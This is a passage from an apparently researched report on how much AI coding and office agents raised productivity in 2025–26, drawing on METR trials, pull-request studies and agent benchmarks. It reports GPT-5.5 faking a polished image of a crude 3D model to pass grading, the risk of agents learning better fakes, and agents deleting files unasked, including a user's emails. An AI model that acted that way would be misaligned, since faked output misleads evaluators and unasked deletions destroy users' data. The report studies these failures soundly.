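Developers can also be wrong about whether a tool helps them. The best-known evidence is METR's first trial, which ran from February to June 2025. In it, 16 experienced open-source developers did 246 tasks on projects they were already working on (Fortune, 2025). METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. According to Platformer, the developers mainly used Cursor with models from the Claude 3.5 era, which came well before the agents this report covers.

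METR found that tasks took developers 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39% longer. According to Dubach, the developers thought AI had cut the time by 20%.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. They worked on more than 800 tasks across 143 repositories. METR (2026) reports that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR calls the first result "a speedup of -18%", which is easy to misread as a slowdown.

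Both intervals include zero, so in either group AI may have made no difference or slowed people slightly. The +19% and −18% figures are also not directly comparable, because the first covers all 16 original developers and the second only the ten who came back. Some of the work was also done before the November models were released.

The more serious problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Participants in the trial had to do about half their tasks by hand, and a growing share of developers refused to join. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI but 20 by hand. Another completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people choosier.

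Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take two hours each by hand, on which AI saves 5% of the time, and one that takes 20 hours by hand but two with AI. Over all ten, AI cuts the work from 38 hours to about 19. If the developer keeps the 20-hour task out of the trial, the measured saving is only 5%. METR thinks this bias affects a minority of developers and tasks, but that minority is likely to include the heaviest users. METR considers its estimates a probable lower bound on the speedup.

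Developers who ran several agents at once also struggled to say how long a task had taken, because they did other work while they waited. Some said that with AI they chose different kinds of tasks or produced work of different quality.

METR concluded that developers were probably sped up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that its data were "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, objected to posts that presented the update as proof of an 18% productivity boost. The developers' refusal to work without AI doesn't prove a large gain either, because the first group was also confident that AI sped them up and was wrong. One participant in the second trial compared working by hand to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber, which may describe comfort as much as speed.

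METR is changing the design and is considering shorter, more intensive experiments, perhaps with higher pay, and fixed tasks that developers can't choose. It could also assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. That would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but it would give AI enthusiasts an even stronger reason not to take part.

### What workers say they gain

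From February to April 2026, METR also surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers and 129 academics and PhD students. METR (2026) distinguishes the speed of work from its value, defined as what workers, their team or their leadership would find valuable. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but the dashboard may hardly matter to the project.

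The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. On three differently worded questions about value, the medians ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. Asked to look back, respondents put the gain in value at 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026. They expected it to reach 2.5 times by March 2027.

The estimate for March 2025 falls within the period of METR's first trial, in which AI slowed developers down. The survey's respondents were different people doing different work, so the two results don't contradict each other, but a remembered gain of 30% from those tools is suspect. The developers in the trial overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5 (1.19 divided by 0.80). If the survey's respondents were wrong by the same factor, the threefold gain in speed would be twofold, and the change in value would be between a slight loss and a gain of a third. There is no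 reason to expect exactly the same error a year later.

METR also doubted the reported gains. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, and its own staff, who knew about the earlier misjudgement, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR also looked into seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two of the value questions. Two of these people had public work that METR could see, and it was confident that both had exaggerated.

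The median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI for a month, but METR puts little weight on this. METR had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the salaries, and some people's answers came to more than they earned.

### Pull requests at one company

Counts of finished work don't depend on developers' estimates of their own productivity. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it said that its engineers who used Codex weekly were shipping roughly 70% more pull requests than before they adopted it. OpenAI was reporting on its own product and did not describe a comparison group.

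He and colleagues did a much more careful study, using records from January 2024 to April 2026 of 802 developers at a mid-sized company that sells software to businesses. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to double their productivity, measured in merged pull requests, within twelve months. Among the 564 developers active for at least three months, the average rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

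That ratio includes everything else that changed at the company. To isolate the effect of AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use it, and subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising with use. Two stricter methods put the average effect of adoption at 14% and 18%, compared with 42% in the simplest model, and neither result was statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers think these methods wrongly attribute much of the gain in early 2026 to other changes over time.

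He et al. found that the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, even though engineers who know their boss is counting pull requests might split their work into smaller ones. Developers also produced about twice as many new features and 2.6 times as many bug fixes. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. These figures don't measure how useful the extra code was. Spending on Claude Code per developer rose about twentyfold from July to April, while pull requests per developer rose 1.7 times.

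The gain was 44% in repositories created since 2022 and 12% in older ones, where it was not statistically significant. This difference supports Lambert's impression that agents are easier to use when building from scratch. METR's first trial, which found a slowdown, used established projects that the developers knew well. But the new developers METR recruited, who came partly from smaller and less mature projects, gained less than the returning ones, so the age of the code can't be the whole explanation.

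He and colleagues could not tell whether the November models caused a jump, because each release coincided with a rapid rise in use across the company. A made-up release date in August 2025 produced as large an effect as the real ones. Demirer and colleagues got clearer evidence by following people who adopted Claude Code soon after its release. The tool's effect on their commits fell and then levelled off under Anthropic's earlier Opus models, then rose sharply once Opus 4.5 came out. The economists attribute the rise more to better models than to practice. This is some of the best evidence that the winter's improvement was real and not just holiday enthusiasm, although it measures commits rather than finished software.

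### From code to releases

Demirer and colleagues followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers and matched each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. They measured output at six stages, from lines of code to releases, the packaged versions users can install. The table shows the increases in output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, for autocomplete in 2022 and for Claude Code in 2025.

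| Stage | Autocomplete | Claude Code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +981% |
| Files changed | +51% | +288% |
| Commits | +36% | +199% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +146% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +49% |
| Releases | +10% | +29% |

The researchers' main result is that all the AI tools together raised commits by 180% and releases by 30%. The comparison is slightly unfair because the 180% includes agents that work alone in the background, and the researchers did not calculate those agents' effect on releases, as Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* Without the background agents, commits rose by about 140%, still far more than the 30% rise in releases.

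The economists explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with further effort, such as review. If the earlier stage's output grows by a factor A and the effort at the next stage stays the same, the next stage's output grows by a factor of

[θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

θ is how strongly a stage responds to material from the stage before, and σ is how easily extra material can replace effort. The model fits the autocomplete results best with θ at about 0.75 and σ at about 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. A low σ means more code is of little use without more work on it. Given the 228% rise in lines, the model predicts a 54% rise in files, a 30% rise in commits and, after the remaining stages, a 9% rise in releases, close to the 10% in the table. Even with unlimited code, releases in the model would rise by less than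 10%.

The researchers call their model highly stylised, and they chose its two numbers to match the pattern it explains. It also holds human effort fixed. Claude Code's users beat the autocomplete figures at every stage, probably because agents help with later stages as well as typing, so the limit could loosen as agents take over more of the process.

Releases are an imperfect measure of finished software. A team that ships once a month may put three times as many features into each version without releasing more often. The estimate for Claude Code also covers only public projects. It is based on about 2,800 of the more than 17,000 adopters, those who had published releases before adopting it.

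App store data helps show whether customers are using the additional software. Apple's store received between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month until early 2025 and about 100,000 in April 2026. Yet each month's new apps together collected roughly the same number of ratings in their first three months as before, and the share with fewer than ten ratings by then rose from about 79% to 86%. Either many of the extra apps aren't very good or people haven't found them yet, and in both cases writing the app was not the main obstacle to having users.

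### The people who read the code

At the company studied by He and colleagues, the obstacle was code review. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, partly because more developers were active, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level. Each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle. The share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to 84%.

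Much of the remaining human review was approval without comment. The share of pull requests on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Because the number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, reviewers still commented on roughly 1.7 times as many, but the number with no written human comment roughly quadrupled. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout. The company kept up with the increase by merging more code with little or no human attention.

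The drawbacks are hard to assess. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, but that measure can miss security holes and code that becomes difficult to maintain. Pull requests labelled as AI-written also took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merging than similar ones by the same author in the same month. The researchers regard their results as an upper bound on what a typical company could expect, because the company they studied had no spending limits and was keen on AI.

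Gains can also be lost in coordination, which is part of the deciding and delivering that Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to speed up least. If an agent makes one programmer twice as fast, decisions about what to build and when to release it come up twice as often, but the people who make them are no faster than before. Demirer recommends smaller teams and moving people to the later stages, so the loss may shrink as companies reorganise. Some of it may also be due to the tool being new.

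Karpathy's judgement that agents "basically work" is easy to defend for an individual programmer, but an employer who applies the employee standard has to ask for more. A newly hired engineer writes code and reviews colleagues' code, so hiring increases both. The agents of early 2026 increased writing far more than reviewing. They had begun to review code too, but whether that counts as an employee's work depends on how many faults they catch, which He and colleagues could not measure.

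## Agents outside software work

Karpathy's employee standard covers any job someone might hand to an agent, so agents' progress in work other than programming is a better test of the ten-year estimate than their coding ability.

### Why coding came first

Language models work best with text. Code, commands, error messages and logs are all text, so a coding agent rarely has to look at a screen. An architect or a video editor works in programs with menus and a mouse, and produces something a client has to see or hear.

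Reinforcement learning suits code well because programmers had automatic checks long before they had agents. No such check can show whether a contract clause protects the client or a slide persuades the board.

Examples of finished programming work are plentiful because open-source projects publish their code and the history of every fix. Other trades publish much less. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer, reports that professionals rarely share complete workflows, which often involve sensitive data or proprietary tools. Most of the public material was beginners' tutorials and fixes for isolated problems.

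Programmers can also roll back most code, but nobody can recall an email from a client's inbox, and a wrong payment may take weeks to recover.

Office jobs lack these advantages to different degrees. A lawyer's draft is text and easy to throw away, but only another lawyer can judge whether it is good. Automatic checks are probably the hardest advantage to replace, because companies could buy examples and keep a person in charge of anything irreversible. One of Newport's readers also suggested a commercial reason for coding's lead, which is that coding agents appeal to executives who hope to cut staff, while an agent that books flights mostly helps consumers. If money explains much of the lead, agents for other work could catch up quickly once companies turn to it.

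### Freelance projects

In October 2025, the month of Karpathy's interview, the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI published *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a test close to the employee standard. It uses 240 projects that professionals had already completed, most of them bought from freelancers on Upwork. The projects include 3D models, floor plans, animated advertisements, audio mixes and data analysis. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours and cost $200.

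An agent receives the client's brief and files and produces its own version. Three people then compare it with the professional's work and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

The best agent at launch was Manus, a general-purpose agent, which succeeded on six projects, or 2.5%. Those six were worth $1,720 of the $143,991 total, so they were mostly the cheaper ones. Evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the agents' submissions and missing parts in 36%. Some agents delivered eight seconds of video when the client wanted eight minutes, or drew a house that changed from one view to the next. The agents did best at audio editing, logos, written reports and charts that needed only code.

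The table gives later results from Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, with each rate converted into a number of projects.

| Agent | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.08% | 5 |
| Manus, at launch | 2.50% | 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.50% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.75% | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, in Cowork | 4.17% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 20 |
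| Claude Fable 5 | 15.80% | 38 |

The winter's releases, which changed many programmers' minds, raised Anthropic's score from five completed projects to ten. An employer would hardly notice the difference, because by February 2026 the best agent still failed 23 of every 24 projects.

Scores rose much faster in mid-2026. Fable 5 reached 15.8%, which The Decoder first reported as 16.1%. The agents also had a much better setup by then. The new runs used Claude Code and Codex with an added tool for operating the screen, on a machine with over 30 professional programs, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Agents had up to 24 hours and $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, compared with $30 at launch. A second agent criticised the work until it was satisfied or the money ran out. The published comparison doesn't include an older model in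 the new setup, so it doesn't show how much of the rise came from the models. Even the doubling from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 may be partly due to the larger budget.

The index isn't a representative sample of office work. Mazeika and colleagues left out back-end programming, which their viewing platform couldn't display and which agents do well. They also left out work that involves teams or talking to clients, which is a large part of most jobs and probably harder for agents. The index is therefore weighted towards design and media, and a low score doesn't show that an agent would do bookkeeping badly.

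The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace its human judges with an AI agent, but the agent was too lenient with newer models. The testers had calibrated it on earlier models, where it matched people's overall acceptance rate of about 3%. It then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, when people had accepted 6.25%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, when people had accepted 8.33%. For a bathroom design, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a crude 3D model. A judge had to open the file to find out, and AI judges are bad at operating 3D modeling software. Training agents to satisfy such a judge might teach them to produce better fakes.

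### Two-minute and two-hour computer tasks

Karpathy had listed computer use among the things agents couldn't do, but their scores on OSWorld, the usual test, improved quickly. Dubach reports that scores rose from 66.3% for Opus 4.5 to 72.7% for Opus 4.6. Both scores are from the revised test, OSWorld-Verified, and Anthropic corrected its system card to say so the day after Opus 4.6's release. In its announcement of Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic charts sixteen months of progress by its Sonnet models, but the scores before Sonnet 4.5 come from the original test, which had different grading and some flawed tasks, so they aren't directly comparable with the later ones.

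The median task on either version takes a person about two minutes, and tasks rarely involve more than one or two programs. OSWorld 2.0, which XLANG Lab and its collaborators released in June 2026, has 108 tasks with a median length of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to submit an expense claim by reading the company's instructions, finding the right amount among messy receipts, matching purchases to bank charges and recovering the employee's details from an old report. While it works, a new email arrives that changes the claim. The evidence also contains an inconsistency that only the user can resolve, so the agent has to stop and ask.

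The best agent in the release, Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of these tasks. It scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, up from Opus 4.6's 72.7%, so the 20.6% reflects a harder test. Percentages from the two tests are not directly comparable.

OSWorld 2.0 also has two kinds of score. The original test graded each task as pass or fail, which works for two-minute jobs, but the new one has about 27 checkpoints per task. Epoch AI explains that the partial score is the average credit earned, while the full score counts only tasks where every checkpoint passes. Opus 4.8's partial score was 54.8% overall and about 43% on the tasks it did not fully complete. An expense claim with the right receipts and the wrong employee number would earn most of the credit, but the finance department would still send it back. The full score is therefore closer to how an employee's work is judged, although the partial score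 is better for spotting progress.

Sonnet 4.6, a model from the winter, completed 8.3% of the tasks. Agents no longer struggled much with clicking and typing, but they forgot constraints, missed messages that arrived midway, guessed when they should have asked, and skipped the final check. They spent less than 7% of their effort on noticing and fixing their own mistakes. Karpathy had complained in January that coding agents made assumptions on his behalf and carried on. Agents outside software seem to have the same fault, without a test suite to catch it.

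Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per task attempted, or roughly $350 per task completed, not including the cost of checking which tasks it had completed. Few employers would pay that much for less than two hours of clerical work.

The agents did much worse on longer tasks, and the models that the researchers plotted by task length completed none of the tasks that take people more than 163 minutes. The Remote Labor Index results show no such decline, and longer projects were if anything slightly easier, probably because its projects differ so much in kind. Current models can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but they can't transcribe a short piece of music. METR's time horizons, which are based on the assumption that longer tasks are harder, are therefore a poor guide to when agents will manage a varied mix of office work.

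By autumn 2026, Steel, which tracks results on the test, listed a best full score of 32.0%, for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, and partial scores above 75%. Steel warns against ranking models closely because a revised release in August changed the tasks and grading, OpenAI used only a subset of the tasks, and Anthropic modified some. Tools and graders also vary. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) describes an agent that could type commands as well as click. One configuration of Qwen served as the agent, simulated user and grader, while the benchmark's makers had used Claude Sonnet 4.6 for the last two roles. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra set a new frontier in computer use, which is plausible but isn't an independent result.

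### Banking, consulting and law

A test from January 2026 comes closer to the work of the accountant Karpathy wanted. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) describes 480 tasks written by investment bankers, management consultants and corporate lawyers. The researchers work at Mercor, which recruits such experts. Teams of professionals first spent five to ten days acting out a project, producing about 166 files on average, with the emails, spreadsheets and slides of a real project. The agent then has to answer a question about the project. For example, it might have to calculate a company's price-to-earnings ratio from the share price in one file and the earnings in another. Experts who tried a fifth of the tasks took 1.37 hours per task on average.

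An agent passes only if its answer meets every criterion. Gemini 3 Flash came first with 24.0%, followed by GPT-5.2 with 23.0%. Opus 4.5, which many programmers regard as the turning point, scored 18.4%. That was practically the same as GPT-5, which came out three months earlier and which they had found unremarkable.

Opus 4.5 scored higher on banking (21.6%) and law (20.2%) than on consulting (13.2%). In eight attempts at each task, it succeeded at least once on 34.0% of tasks but every time on only 8.8%. A manager could safely delegate the tasks it always completed, but would first need to identify them.

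Gemini 3 Flash was both the grader and the top-scoring model. Its verdicts agreed with experts' on 98.5% of 747 checked criteria, which reduces the concern that it favored itself. Grading was easier than on the Remote Labor Index because experts had written each criterion as a statement that is either true or false. Such specific criteria also make the test easier than an employee's job. The prompt states what to produce, every necessary file is provided, and 422 of the tasks need only a written reply.

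Agents do much better on other tests. In GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks from autumn 2025, human raters preferred Claude Opus 4.1's work to a professional's in 47% of cases, according to Windfall Trust's *Brief #1*. That model was already out when Karpathy said agents didn't work. GDPval's tasks are self-contained and come with detailed instructions, while freelance clients tend to be vague, so this result is compatible with the weaker results on freelance work. Together they suggest that much of the difficulty is working out what the client wants.

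Opus 4.6 scored nearly 150 points higher than GPT-5.2 in February on a version of GDPval run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026), which means it would win about 70% of head-to-head comparisons. Anthropic reported a 190-point gain over Opus 4.5, which means Opus 4.6 would win about 75%. These results are good evidence that models improved outside coding that winter. But the scores come from comparing models with each other, so they don't show whether a client would accept the work.

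Agents then improved quickly at professional work, as they did at freelance work. Mercor's *Opus 5 tops the APEX-Agents leaderboard* gives Claude Opus 5 a score of 43.5%, more than twice Opus 4.5's score. The best models do about as well on Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a separate set of 122 professional tasks, but still fail more than half the time on both benchmarks. On the Snorkel tasks, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 45.9%, Opus 5.5 has 43.4% and GPT-6 Astra has 42.6%.

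### Cowork and OpenClaw

Early in 2026, two products brought the coding agent's way of working to people who don't program. Claude Cowork is Anthropic's commercial agent for everyday work, and OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers. Both can browse the web, manage files, write and run code, and operate desktop programs. In February, Anthropic put Opus 4.6 into Cowork, improved its Excel add-in and released a trial version for PowerPoint.

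These products weaken Newport's complaint that nobody had built a Claude Code for other work, though more because they exist than because of how well they perform. Anthropic said that early users of Sonnet 4.6 saw "human-level capability" in tasks like navigating a complex spreadsheet or filling in a long web form, but acknowledged that the model still lagged behind the most skilled people. In an independent test, Opus 4.6 in Cowork completed ten of 240 freelance projects.

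A reader of Newport's essay wrote that they had agreed with him until OpenClaw appeared, and now thought that agents could replace some people within a few years. But Summer Yue's deleted emails show the damage an agent with general access can do. Yue was a senior author of the Remote Labor Index paper, so she knew better than most users how often agents failed. Such deletions were rare in tests. Agents deleted files that nobody had asked them to delete in 36 of the 30,720 runs of APEX-Agents, 21 of them with GPT-5.2. At that overall rate, an agent given 20 jobs a day would delete files unasked about once every six weeks.

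### Whether firms or agents were slow

Some companies were beginning to deploy agents at scale by January 2026. Vidgen and colleagues name three, Box, Salesforce and Databricks, all of which sell software.

One explanation for slow adoption elsewhere is that companies haven't reorganised. Another of Newport's readers compared agents to the computers of 2000, which brought benefits only after firms had redesigned their processes around them, and thought that doing this for AI might take decades. The professionals Vidgen and colleagues surveyed spent 47% of their time on the core tasks of their jobs, and the rest on meetings, messages, administration, learning and unproductive time. An agent that did all the core work instantly would make such a person at most 1.9 times as productive. In coding, too, much of the gain didn't reach customers, since Claude Code raised commits far more than releases.

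Resistance to change may not explain why companies were slow to adopt agents outside software, since many companies adopted coding agents within months. Software firms are unusually comfortable with new tools, which weakens the comparison. But an ordinary law firm had a simpler reason to wait in the winter of 2025–26, because the best agent failed about three of every four legal tasks and a lawyer would have had to check them all to find the ones done correctly.

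The agents' own failures therefore seem enough to explain slow adoption outside software in the winter of 2025–26. By late 2026, when agents passed more than 40% of professional tasks, company habits probably mattered more. Anthropic points out that almost every organisation has old software that is hard to connect to anything else. An agent that could reliably use a screen would solve this problem, although it looks organisational.

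In November 2026, OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork, reported that demand for freelancers was shifting between kinds of work and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and more hours. Clients were evidently still paying people for these projects. But these clients wanted AI involved, so the finding is weak evidence about jobs that clients had stopped posting because an agent could do them.
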